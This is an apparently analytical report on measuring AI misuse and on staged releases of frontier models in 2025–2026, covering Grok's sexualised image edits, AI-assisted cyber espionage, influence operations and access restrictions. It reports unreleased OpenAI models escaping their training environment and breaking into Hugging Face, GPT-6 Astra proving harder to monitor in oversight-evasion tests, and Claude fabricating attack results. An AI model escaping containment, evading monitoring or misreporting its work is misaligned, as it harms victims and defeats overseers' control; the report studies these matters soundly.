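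The child-safety figures are somewhat easier to interpret. They count Anthropic's reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material. Most reports in 2026 came from hash matching, which compares the digital fingerprints of uploaded files with those of known abuse images. A classifier that looks for previously unknown images produced 2,018 of the 15,079 reports, so it accounts for at most a fifth of the increase over the previous half-year. Hash matching alone produced 12,614 reports, two and a half times the previous half-year's total from all methods.

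This suggests that uploads of known abuse material did rise, though Anthropic may have begun checking more of its products, and it also changed the unit from pieces of content to reports. A match shows only that someone uploaded an existing image, not that Claude helped the person make one or that a more capable model would have made any difference.

### What a threat report selects

Companies also publish threat reports, which describe selected cases in detail. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, propaganda and the surveillance of dissidents. Anthropic warns that these are its most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse. They show what some people have managed to do, but not how many others tried. An increase in cases from one report to the next may only mean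 that Anthropic hired more investigators.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) of Anthropic tried to measure how serious misuse was across 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the holder's intent and skill, how much the model could help, and the actual or likely damage. The share that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

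The researchers chose these accounts because they had enough detail to classify what each one did. The sample is less than 0.06% of the bans in that period, and the researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the change. The sample had about one medium- or high-risk account for every two low-risk ones in the first half-year, and about five for every four in the second. If only the selection of accounts had changed, a medium- or high-risk account would have had to become about two and a half times as likely to enter the sample, relative to a low-risk one. That is a big change for six months, but it's possible for a team that was learning what serious attacks look like.

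Guru and colleagues also report that more account holders, including some with little skill, asked for help inside a network they had apparently already entered. That supports a real shift towards more dangerous use, although only 54 of the 832 used the model to move between machines inside a victim's network. The researchers also conclude that the number of people using AI for cyberattacks is growing, but a sample chosen for its detail can't show that, because its size depends on how many accounts the investigators wrote up.

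According to the September report, these more serious attacks mostly didn't involve Anthropic's strongest models. The people in its case studies used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and the only case involving a Fable or Mythos model was one of copying it through distillation. Safeguards on the stronger models may have kept attackers away. Attackers may also have found the older models good enough, or used the newer ones without Anthropic noticing. Misuse could therefore become more serious without the newest model reaching the people responsible.

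### Grok's image editor

Misuse of Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, shows much more clearly what mass access can lead to. On 29 December 2025, X launched a feature that let people edit pictures with Grok. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reports that users didn't need a subscription until 9 January. Many users used the feature to undress people in photographs or put them in revealing clothes.

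The best-known count comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. It sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X in the 11 days to 8 January, and used AI to help sort them. It classed 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised, and scaled this up to an estimated total of 3,002,712. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the result.

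The total comes from a random sample of 20,000, which is large enough that chance would move it by only about 1% either way, though its last few digits are not meaningful. The definition matters more, because it covers much more than nudity. The examples in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* include a child's school selfie edited to show her in a bikini. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the group did not examine the users' requests or the original photographs, or establish who had consented. Some of the three million may therefore show adults who don't exist or who edited pictures of themselves.

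The New York Times (2026) made its own, more conservative count, which covered nine days and left out men and children. It found at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, 41% of Grok's posts. That is about 200,000 images a day, compared with about 273,000 in the other estimate. The two figures are reasonably close given that the groups used different definitions. The newspaper reported that Grok had produced more such images in days than other websites had in their entire collections of sexualised deepfakes.

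The estimate for children is less precise because it is based on only 101 images in the sample. Scaling up from those gives 23,338 images, but sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Any mistakes in judging people's ages would add to that uncertainty.

X's audience can't have changed much in the last days of December, so user growth doesn't explain the surge. The ability wasn't new either, since Kapoor and colleagues had described in 2024 how a novice could make sexual images of a real person on a laptop. X offered that ability for free to its very large existing audience and published the results where the victim and her acquaintances could find them. It also failed to block requests that a fairly simple rule would have caught. A company with the same audience and better safeguards might have had a far smaller problem.

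X responded on 9 January by limiting image generation on the network to paying users. Five days later, it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. CCDH's count ends the day before the first restriction, so it can't show how much either restriction reduced the number of new images.

The restrictions didn't undo the harm, since 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in the sample were still in public posts on 15 January. The restrictions may not have ended the practice on X either. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh argues that the problem of AI-generated sexual images made without consent extends far beyond Grok there, and that X blocked research into it by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch. If people moved to other tools, a fall in Grok's output would overstate the improvement.

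### When a small share is a million people

When a service has hundreds of millions of users, something that almost never happens to any one of them can still happen to a great many people. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the number of people was

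$$0.0015 \times 800 \text{ million} = 1.2 \text{ million a week.}$$

These people were in danger and weren't misusing ChatGPT, so the figure doesn't belong in a count of misuse. It also doesn't mean that ChatGPT caused their distress. Many would have had suicidal thoughts anyway, and some may have found it easier to tell a chatbot than another person. But the figure shows how many people a poor answer could affect. At a billion weekly users, the same rate would give 1.5 million people.

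Small rates are also hard to measure. If a detector wrongly flagged one in a thousand users who had shown no sign of suicidal planning, it would produce about 800,000 false cases a week, equal to two-thirds of the estimated total. A company looking for rare misuse has the same difficulty, and people with something to hide will also try to avoid triggering the detector.

### Thirty targets, a handful of break-ins

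User counts are almost no help in assessing the other kind of misuse, in which a few capable people do serious damage. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. That November, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that the group had used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

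By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work on its own, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. The same staff could have run five to ten times as many operations if labour had been the group's only constraint, but it evidently wasn't. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up results, such as passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its output.

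The model's share of the work doesn't measure uplift either, because a well-funded state group might have broken into the same organisations with more staff and a few more weeks. If "a handful" means five, the group's success rate was about 17%, but nobody can tell whether that is an improvement without knowing its success rate when it doesn't use Claude. Claude may mainly have saved the group time and wages, which would still matter if it used the savings to attack more organisations.

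heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports several outside experts' objections to the account. Daniel Card, a security researcher, called the account a marketing stunt. Kevin Beaumont, a security expert, complained that Anthropic had published none of the digital traces that would let others check their own systems for the attackers. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that the attackers could have got so much more out of the models than everyone else does.

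Beaumont's objection is the most serious, because without those traces outsiders could check very little. Tentler's is weaker, since a patient, well-funded group might well get more out of a model than an ordinary customer does. Card is right that the story made Claude look powerful, but it also revealed that spies had used Anthropic's product to break into companies and government agencies, which a company would not normally advertise. The critics objected less to the idea that AI speeds up hacking, which heise describes as the consensus.

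Anthropic's September 2026 report makes the general claim more believable. It describes a Russian-speaking spy who targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and criminals who broke into one software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The report includes technical traces for some of its cases and notes that Microsoft had separately written about one of the spy's techniques. This supports the claim that the attacks happened, but the evidence for how much of the work Claude did comes only from Anthropic.

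Anthropic concludes that the method it described in November 2025 has spread to every kind of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. If so, the capability went from a state group to ordinary criminals in well under a year. But Anthropic also knew by then what such operations looked like, so it would have found more of them even if their number had stayed the same.

Account records can miss these people. One of the criminals stole a customer's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A count of users would attribute that activity to the customer. Checks on new customers wouldn't have stopped it, because the customer was genuine.

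### Propaganda that nobody reads

Influence operations are campaigns that try to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. Their activity is particularly easy to mistake for effect. A model can write thousands of comments in an afternoon, but they sway opinion only if people read and believe them.

Companies often rate influence campaigns on the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution, which runs from 1 to 6. A Category 2 campaign is active on several platforms but shows little sign of reaching real people. None of the five operations OpenAI reported on in May 2024 scored above Category 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). Ratings in later reports cover a wider range.

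| Operation | Activity | Recorded effect | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on TikTok and Facebook | Thousands of comments | Most got no response, and none got ten likes, replies or shares | 2 |
| Commercial network of about 70 fake news sites | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Little visible engagement | 2 |
| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | Daily content | FM broadcasts and pick-up by local outlets | 4 |
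| Russian front organisation in Latin America | Internal reports, forged documents, audio scripts | Fact-checks and official denials | 5 |

The first row comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, the middle two from Anthropic's September report, and the last from OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026).

The number of texts a model writes is a poor guide to how many people a campaign influences. The operation that produced nearly 9,000 articles had almost no audience, while the radio campaign reached people because it had a radio station. Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the material.

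The Latin American case is the first that OpenAI has rated as Category 5, but it is weak evidence that AI had made propaganda more effective since 2024. The operators ran a supposed research centre, whose local employees apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. Much of what the centre published seems to have been those employees' own research (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them make campaign material with it (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*).

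The operators used the model for some forged documents and audio scripts, and some false claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. These denials are better evidence than the operators' own reports, since the operators had an obvious reason to exaggerate to their boss. A denial shows that a claim reached people whom officials cared about, but not that those people believed it or that the operators needed AI to write the forgery. OpenAI considers the operation very similar to those from before AI, with some of the work made easier.

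The same OpenAI report describes an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT in two ways, with very different results. The operators generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies. They also invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish long articles and pitches to editors, and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets. One outlet had almost two million Facebook followers, though that is its potential audience, not the number of people who read the articles. By getting editors to accept the articles, the operators reached readers their fake accounts did not have.

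OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia or Iran, but both groups connected through VPNs. Country restrictions gave very little protection against organised groups like these.

Several other campaigns from 2026 had less success. In June, OpenAI found no sign that Chinese operations, including one that criticised the building of American data centres, had spread in any meaningful way. CyberScoop pointed out that OpenAI isn't neutral on data centres, since it is trying to raise money for them, and that engagement is an imperfect measure of impact. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described an elaborate fake think tank with apparently small audiences. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of such campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.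 When a company stops an operation early, it also can't learn what the operation would have achieved.

### Do attacks follow releases?

If new models caused more attacks, incidents should rise at some point after a launch. One place to look for this is the yearly study of data breaches by Verizon, the American telecoms company. According to *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), 31% of breaches began with the exploitation of a software flaw. Software flaws overtook stolen credentials as the most common way in for the first time in the study's 19 years.

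This change is consistent with AI making flaws easier to find and exploit, but Verizon's data come from 2025, so they can't reflect anything attackers did with GPT-6 Astra or its contemporaries. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) also points to a more ordinary explanation, that organisations had got worse at fixing known flaws. Tenable sells products that help them do this, so it has an interest in that explanation. Both explanations may be true, since slow repairs matter more when attackers are fast.

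The share of breaches that begin with a software flaw can also rise when the number of those breaches doesn't. Suppose 200 of 1,000 breaches in one year begin with a software flaw. If better passwords cut the other 800 to 445 the next year and the 200 stay constant, the share rises from 20% to 31%. Verizon's report also isn't fully independent of the company records, because it includes some of Guru and colleagues' results from Anthropic.

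Fraud was growing fast before chatbots became popular. Losses reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center roughly doubled between 2019 and 2021, from $3.5 billion to $6.9 billion. They rose by about 60% between 2022 and 2024, from $10.3 billion to $16.6 billion. Because losses grew by a larger percentage before ChatGPT was released, the later rise alone is very weak evidence that AI increased fraud. The comparison doesn't show that AI had no effect, since the pandemic and the spread of cryptocurrency make the earlier period unusual.

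Launch dates are a poor way to test whether new models increase attacks. The big developers release models so often that almost any rise in attacks will come soon after a release. Many victims discover a break-in only weeks or months later, and yearly statistics blur the timing further. The effect may also be small. If attacks normally vary by 10% from month to month, a 3% increase caused by a new model would not be visible in a year or two of data, even if it included some very damaging attacks.

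Misuse of open-weight models is especially hard to track because anyone can download and run them without oversight. If criminals switch to an open-weight model after Anthropic bans them, the company's figures may fall while crime stays the same. If a strong open model comes out in the same month as a closed one, incident totals can't show which one attackers used. Investigators can sometimes identify the model from an attacker's files, but they recover those files in only a small fraction of attacks.

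A sudden change in access to a single product would be a better test than a launch. Access to Grok's image editor changed three times within 17 days: at the launch, when it was limited to paying users, and when revealing edits were blocked. Daily counts through the end of January, for Grok and for other tools whose images people post on X, would show how much each restriction reduced the total and how many people switched to another tool. X could produce the counts for Grok from its own records.

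## 2026: A billion users, and the strongest models released in stages

X restricted Grok's image editor only after users had made the images. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their strongest models before general release, giving access to selected organisations first and ordinary customers later. Meanwhile, ChatGPT grew from 900 million to 1.2 billion weekly users, more than nine in ten of them on plans that don't include OpenAI's strongest model.

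### From 900 million to 1.2 billion

OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. On 28 July 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that ChatGPT was only just reaching that number. TNW's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) calls this the first real sign that even the market leader was falling short of its own forecasts. The target was ambitious but not absurd, since ChatGPT gained about 50 million weekly users a month in late summer 2025, and at that pace October's 800 million would have become about 940 million by New Year. Instead, growth fell to around 20 million a month and stayed there until July.

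Then it sped up sharply.

| Date in 2026 | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| February | Over 900 million | Weekly ChatGPT users |
| May | 1 billion | Monthly users of the ChatGPT app, an outside estimate |
| 31 July | Over 1 billion | "Active users" of ChatGPT, Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| 6 August | 1 billion | Weekly ChatGPT users |
| 29 September | 1.2 billion | Weekly ChatGPT users |
| 2 November | 1.2 billion | Weekly ChatGPT users |
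| Early December | Over 1.2 billion | Weekly ChatGPT users |

All of these figures come from OpenAI except the May estimate, which is by the research company Sensor Tower and was reported in ICTbusiness' *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Monthly Users in Record Time*. That estimate counts monthly users, which makes it larger than a weekly figure would be, but it leaves out the website, which makes it smaller. These differences partly cancel, so both companies could be right even though Sensor Tower put ChatGPT at a billion users two months before OpenAI did.

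The July figure differs in scope from the earlier ones. It covered ordinary chat, Codex and ChatGPT Work, which carries out tasks in other applications, according to a story by the news agency AFP carried by CTV News. A week later, OpenAI reported a billion people a week for ChatGPT alone. Most users of the other two products presumably chat as well, so the overlap must be large.

OpenAI said on 29 September that ChatGPT had reached 1.2 billion weekly users, according to the Russian business news agency ПРАЙМ (*Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек*, 2026). That is 200 million more in under eight weeks, after a gain of 100 million in the previous five months. Rounding may exaggerate the increase, since a rise from 1.04 to 1.16 billion would also be reported as a rise from 1.0 to 1.2 billion. The increase also coincided with students returning from their holidays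 and came just after free users got unlimited text chats.

GPT-6 can't explain much of the growth. Publicity for Astra may have attracted some people, but free users had no GPT-6 model in ordinary chat until 8 October, and the number of users has hardly changed since. Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer products, still put it at 1.2 billion on 2 November, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. As in 2025, the timing of the fastest growth had little to do with who could use the best model.

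The count also includes some people more than once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) cites a footnote in Chatterji and colleagues' 2025 study, according to which OpenAI counted signed-in users by account and signed-out visitors by browser cookie. Someone with both a work and a personal account counts twice, as does a signed-out visitor who clears their cookies and returns. If one person in ten were counted twice, a count of 1.2 billion would represent about 1.09 billion people. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people are counted more than once, or whether the company still counts this way.

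User numbers may matter less to OpenAI in future. Radar Digital cites a Bloomberg report that Greg Brockman has told staff to prioritize the present value of future revenue over the number of active users.

### One user in twelve pays

In February, OpenAI had more than 50 million individual subscribers and over 9 million paying business users. By early December, ChatGPT had over 100 million paying users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. If the December figure includes business users, the number of paying users rose by about 70% while the weekly audience grew by a third, and the share of users who pay rose from 6.6% to 8.3%.

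Not all paying subscribers can use Astra. Those on the Go plan, which costs $8 a month in the United States, get the same model as free users in ordinary chat. OpenAI hasn't published how many Go subscribers there are, but excluding them probably puts the share of ChatGPT users who could choose Astra in December somewhat below 8%.

Rivals' figures measure different things. Rijo's report on Google's October results put the Gemini app at just over a billion monthly users. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, its new personal agent, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Those sign-ups took place over a month and a half, and some of those people may never have come back. For Claude, the most informative figures are for businesses, such as the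 nearly 2,000 customers that pay Anthropic at least $1 million a year. That figure doesn't show how many people use Claude, since one customer might be a bank with 50,000 employees using it and another a start-up whose software calls it all day with little human supervision.

These numbers don't support a ranking, since even Gemini's monthly billion isn't comparable with ChatGPT's weekly count.

### Sixty-three days with Mythos

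The public learned of Anthropic's Mythos models from a data leak in March 2026. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from general release because it was so much better than earlier models at finding weaknesses in software. Selected organisations could use it through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to let security professionals strengthen their defences first, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*.

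Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* describes a test that shows why the company was worried. Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit (working attack code) for an already public flaw in the core of Windows. Many organisations take weeks to install repairs for public flaws, so an attacker who can write an exploit in half an hour has nearly all of that time to use it. Tenable's reading of Verizon's breach data was that organisations had been getting slower at installing them.

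To use a head start, software makers therefore have to find and repair flaws, and their customers have to install the repairs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Glasswing's members found 1,000 serious flaws, that software makers repaired 600 of them within the 63 days, and that half of the affected machines had the repairs by then. The programme would have removed 30% of the danger. The machines without the repairs might be worse off than before, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed.

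In their accounts of the June launch, neither Nolan nor Axios reports how many flaws members had fixed, and Anthropic hadn't made wider release depend on that number. According to Axios, it depended on whether the company could build good enough safeguards. When the public version came out on 9 June, Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, attributed the timing to growing confidence in those safeguards. Defenders got 63 days because that was how long Anthropic took to prepare its safeguards. That may have been too short for defenders, and nobody outside the programme can easily tell.

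Holding Mythos back would have achieved little if a rival had reached the same ability in the meantime. OpenAI's best public model that summer seems to have been well behind the company's next model. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, scored 5.5% on a hacking benchmark on which GPT-6 Astra later scored 100%, according to Free Press Journal. Astra reached its first outside organisations on 3 September, 149 days after Mythos Preview did.

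But OpenAI had dangerous models internally before that. In July, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from their closed training environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face made it public. So OpenAI had models capable of a real attack about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos, though their abilities may have differed from Mythos's in important ways.

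The evidence suggests that Anthropic's restriction kept this level of ability from the general public for a while. But staged release only restricts customers, and the summer's best-known AI break-in was carried out by models that no customer could use, so no such restriction would have protected the victim.

### Two names for the same model

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. In collaboration with the US government, it also released Claude Mythos 5, which was less restricted, to the organisations that already had the preview, a small group of security specialists and infrastructure providers.

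Fable 5 passed certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and the copying of models to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, which answered most of them. Anthropic's early data showed that at least 95% of sessions used only Fable's responses.

The safeguards had little effect on most customers. But if 5% of sessions involved a handover and one session in 10,000 was malicious (a hypothetical rate), at least 499 of every 500 sessions that set off the safeguards were innocent. Penn told Axios that Anthropic was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected needless handovers to become rarer. In August the company loosened its biology filters considerably.

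Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice as much as Opus 4.8. Anthropic was working on a more standard way for people outside the vetted group to apply for the full model, but Penn had no timeline for it.

### Astra's short wait

Most of GPT-6 Astra's delay came before its launch, while OpenAI rebuilt its safety tools after the Hugging Face break-in. Hall reported that customers of Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity platform, got access only one day before the first Business and Pro subscribers.

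Pro subscribers were used to getting new models on launch day, and they left many complaints on OpenAI employees' posts. In his apology, Altman said he hoped people could use Astra over the weekend but couldn't promise it. Free Press Journal reported that every paying group OpenAI had named at launch had access by Monday 7 September, so the wait lasted at most four days.

The four-day delay Altman apologised for was long enough to notice whether the model was crashing or misbehaving badly in front of real users, but much too short for anyone to repair software that Astra might attack. OpenAI addressed that danger with a separate, more serious restriction, which limited Astra's most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Paying subscribers didn't get those abilities on 7 September either.

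OpenAI had another reason to watch its first customers closely. Axios reported that, in tests of whether Astra could evade oversight, OpenAI found the model harder to monitor than earlier ones and called the decline serious. Astra came with extra monitoring for when an agent may have misread its instructions. According to OpenAI, the system could pause a conversation to let the user decide whether to continue.

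### November: cheaper models and a wider Critical rating

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but scrapped it after it failed to meet the company's safety and alignment standards in internal tests, according to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. The next Astra released to customers was GPT-6.2, on 17 November. This time, no separate group got access first. Developers and subscribers to the $20 Plus plan or more expensive plans could all use it on launch day.

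Access depended on the user's plan, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Plus and Pro subscribers could pick either GPT-6.2 Astra or the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol in ChatGPT Work and Codex. For companies and universities on the Enterprise and Edu plans, both models were off until an administrator turned them on, so an employee of a cautious firm might wait longer than a student with a personal subscription. Ordinary chat kept its existing models. OpenAI's announcement didn't mention the Free and Go plans.

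The most important change in GPT-6.2's safety ratings is that Sol, OpenAI's everyday paid model, joined the flagship, Astra, at the Critical level for cybersecurity. GPT-6 Astra had been the first OpenAI model to reach that level, and it took eleven weeks for Sol to reach it too. In October, OpenAI had rated the chat version of GPT-6 Sol one level lower, at High. Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a fifth of what Astra cost in September.

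The rating describes what the model could do, but customers can't use all of those capabilities. OpenAI tightened its safeguards against riskier hacking requests at the same time. It acknowledged that they might interfere with legitimate security testing, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released with a High rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI development.

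Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had come out eight days earlier. Willison (2026) points out in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* that OpenAI and Anthropic charge the same for their top public models, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, down from $10 and $50. He also notes that Astra scored slightly below Fable on various benchmarks. Both companies withhold some of their strongest models' capabilities from the public. Anthropic sells the restricted and less restricted versions under different names, while OpenAI calls both Astra, which makes it easy to forget that subscribers get a more restricted model than trusted testers do.

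A 20% price cut doesn't always make a job 20% cheaper. Willison asks every new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle and records the cost. At one high level of effort, the drawing cost 17.7 cents with GPT-6.2 Astra and 33.9 cents with GPT-6 Astra. At the maximum level, it cost 88.7 cents with GPT-6.2 Astra and 63.2 cents with GPT-6 Astra, because the newer model wrote much more. Each figure comes from a single drawing, so the differences are partly due to chance.

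Agents benefit from a bigger discount on repeated text, whose price fell from $1 to $0.40 per million tokens. An agent that reads two million tokens, nine-tenths of them repeated, and writes 100,000 would have cost $8.80 with the old Astra. It costs $6.32 with the new one, or 28% less.

### What free users get

People on the free plan have had several different models since July, and none of them was OpenAI's strongest.

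When GPT-5.6 came out that month, only paid plans included its flagship model, Sol. Free and Go users could use Terra, the middle model, in ChatGPT Work and Codex, but stayed on an older default in ordinary chat, according to Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026). They moved to GPT-5.6 Luna in August and to GPT-6 Luna in October. The November models didn't change ordinary chat, so in early December GPT-6 Luna was still the newest model most ChatGPT users could use there.

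OpenAI and The Decoder had a minor dispute over whether the August change benefited free users. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* said it restricted them to OpenAI's weakest model. OpenAI objected that Luna was better than GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous free default, and that free users' capabilities had only grown. The Decoder accepted this but stood by its main point that free users no longer had any access to OpenAI's frontier reasoning models.

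Both are right. The lost access had already been very limited, and how much its loss matters depends on the task. In OpenAI's internal test on financial, medical and legal topics, answers with at least one factual error were about 62% less common with Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68% less common with Sol. If the old model made an error in 20 of every 100 answers, Luna would make one in about eight and Sol in about six. Someone checking a tax rule would hardly notice the difference between the free and the paid model, but someone who wants an agent to work through a large body of code would notice it at once.

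GPT-6 Luna's safety results were mixed. *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了*, a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), covers OpenAI's tests. Luna resisted long jailbreaking attempts better than GPT-5.6 Sol had. But it scored 0.734 on a test of whether a model avoids encouraging emotional dependence in teenagers, down from GPT-5.6 Luna's 0.927. If the score is the share of conversations that went acceptably, the failure rate rose from about 7% to 27%. Because Luna is the free model, a fault like this could affect far more people than a fault in Astra, even though Luna is much less capable.

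OpenAI rates both versions of Luna as High for biology and chemistry, the same category as GPT-5 Thinking a year earlier. The category is broad, so two models in it may differ greatly. In one year, free users went from one message a day with a High-rated model, which they had to select themselves, to unlimited messages with one by default. In the formula for expected harm, $m$ for that category rose from a small share of users to nearly everyone. OpenAI evidently trusts its safeguards at this level. It limits models at the next level, Critical, to paying customers, but if the pattern of the past year holds, free users will get one before long.

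### Risk or a shortage of computing power

Restrictions made for safety and those made to save money can look alike from outside, but one way to tell them apart is by what would lift them. A limit based on risk should depend on who the user is or what they are asking for, while one based on computing power should depend on how much they pay or use.

| Restriction | How long it lasted | Likeliest reason |
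|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview only for selected organisations | 63 days | Risk |
| GPT-6 Astra delayed before launch | Several weeks | Risk |
| Astra only for Daybreak organisations | One to four days | Unclear |
| GPT-6.1 Astra cancelled | For good | Risk |
| Free users without any Astra | Over 90 days by early December | Cost |
| Fastest version of Astra only on the $500 plan | Since 29 September | Cost |

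The last two are the clearest. A person can get Astra for $20 without any check on their intentions, so keeping it from free users does very little to stop criminals. Luna is very cheap to run. OpenAI launched it at a fifth of Sol's price and, as CTV News reported, cut that by 80% on 30 July, a week before announcing unlimited free chats. Luna then cost about a twenty-fifth as much as Sol, if Sol's price hadn't changed.

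Limits on the more expensive plans have also changed for reasons unrelated to danger. On 29 September, OpenAI reopened its $200 plan to new subscribers but reduced the usage it included. A month later, it cancelled the reduction and doubled the lower allowance. The company may have found more computing power, or it may have feared losing subscribers to Anthropic.

Astra's first four days are harder to explain. OpenAI started with customers of a cybersecurity platform, which fits a plan to help defenders. But I see no obvious safety reason to make $20 subscribers wait once Business customers and the $100 and $200 subscribers had the model, so my guess is that OpenAI was short of chips. Alternatively, it may have wanted to watch a smaller number of people first and used price to choose them.

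Even the Mythos restriction may have been partly due to a shortage of computing power. The model was expensive to run, judging by Fable's price, and a company short of computing power loses less by restricting such a model than one with spare chips. Anthropic's stated reason is still more convincing, because the public version came with filters on particular subjects, which a company wouldn't build just to save computing power.

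### Was the staging worth it?

There is a good case for staged release in cybersecurity, because software can be repaired. A few organisations maintain programs that billions of devices run, and one repair by Microsoft protects everyone who installs it. People who never had access to Mythos can therefore benefit from someone else's access. Staging provides the period for adaptation that Pilz and colleagues wrote about, which is most useful when those few organisations are among the first to get the model.

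The argument applies poorly to biology, where defences such as better vaccines take years to develop. Protection there has to come from vetting and from safeguards that stay in place after the public launch.

Vetting lets a defender use abilities that the company blocks for users it hasn't vetted. But somebody has to choose the defenders, and the choice tends to favour large American organisations. OpenAI's Rosalind Academic Plan, for example, is open only to laboratories at American universities. It offers approved laboratories up to 30 free ChatGPT seats, with access to GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life sciences model, after a further check. A virologist in Nairobi may need the model more and pose no greater risk, but a company in San Francisco would find it harder to check her.

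The unfairness is worse when the people left out face the same attackers. A hospital or a small software firm doesn't get Mythos, but criminals may attack it with whatever tools they can find. OpenAI partly addresses this with Codex Security Cloud, which scans a customer's code for flaws and prepares repairs for a person to review. The service runs restricted models from the Daybreak programme, which customers can use only inside it. This lets far more organisations benefit from a dangerous ability without giving them direct control. The service still costs money, and a firm needs someone who can judge whether a proposed repair is right.

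Critics can also point to the companies' motives. Anthropic released Fable 5 just over a week after filing confidential papers for a stock market launch, and a model described as "too dangerous to release" gets a lot of free publicity. The first customers for a restricted model are also often the ones that pay the most. But Anthropic gave up two months of general sales of its most expensive model when it presumably wanted to show investors as much revenue as possible. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence that safety tests can stop a launch, though OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel, since a model that ignores its instructions is a bad product. A delay can still be useful when the company's motives are mixed, but it is risky to let the company alone decide when the delay should end.

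Fable and Mythos are the same model, so anyone who defeats Fable's safeguards gets much of what Anthropic meant to keep for vetted users. Suppose 20 determined attackers have access to the public version and the safeguards fail against each of them with a chance of 5%. The probability that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

Even safeguards that stop 95% of attackers would probably let someone through here. If the same company admits only people it has checked and one attacker slips in, it has one attacker to find and far fewer accounts to search. Vetting can fail too, for example when a thief steals a vetted user's key and gains that user's permissions. Anthropic's September report describes a criminal who gained an ordinary customer's permissions this way.

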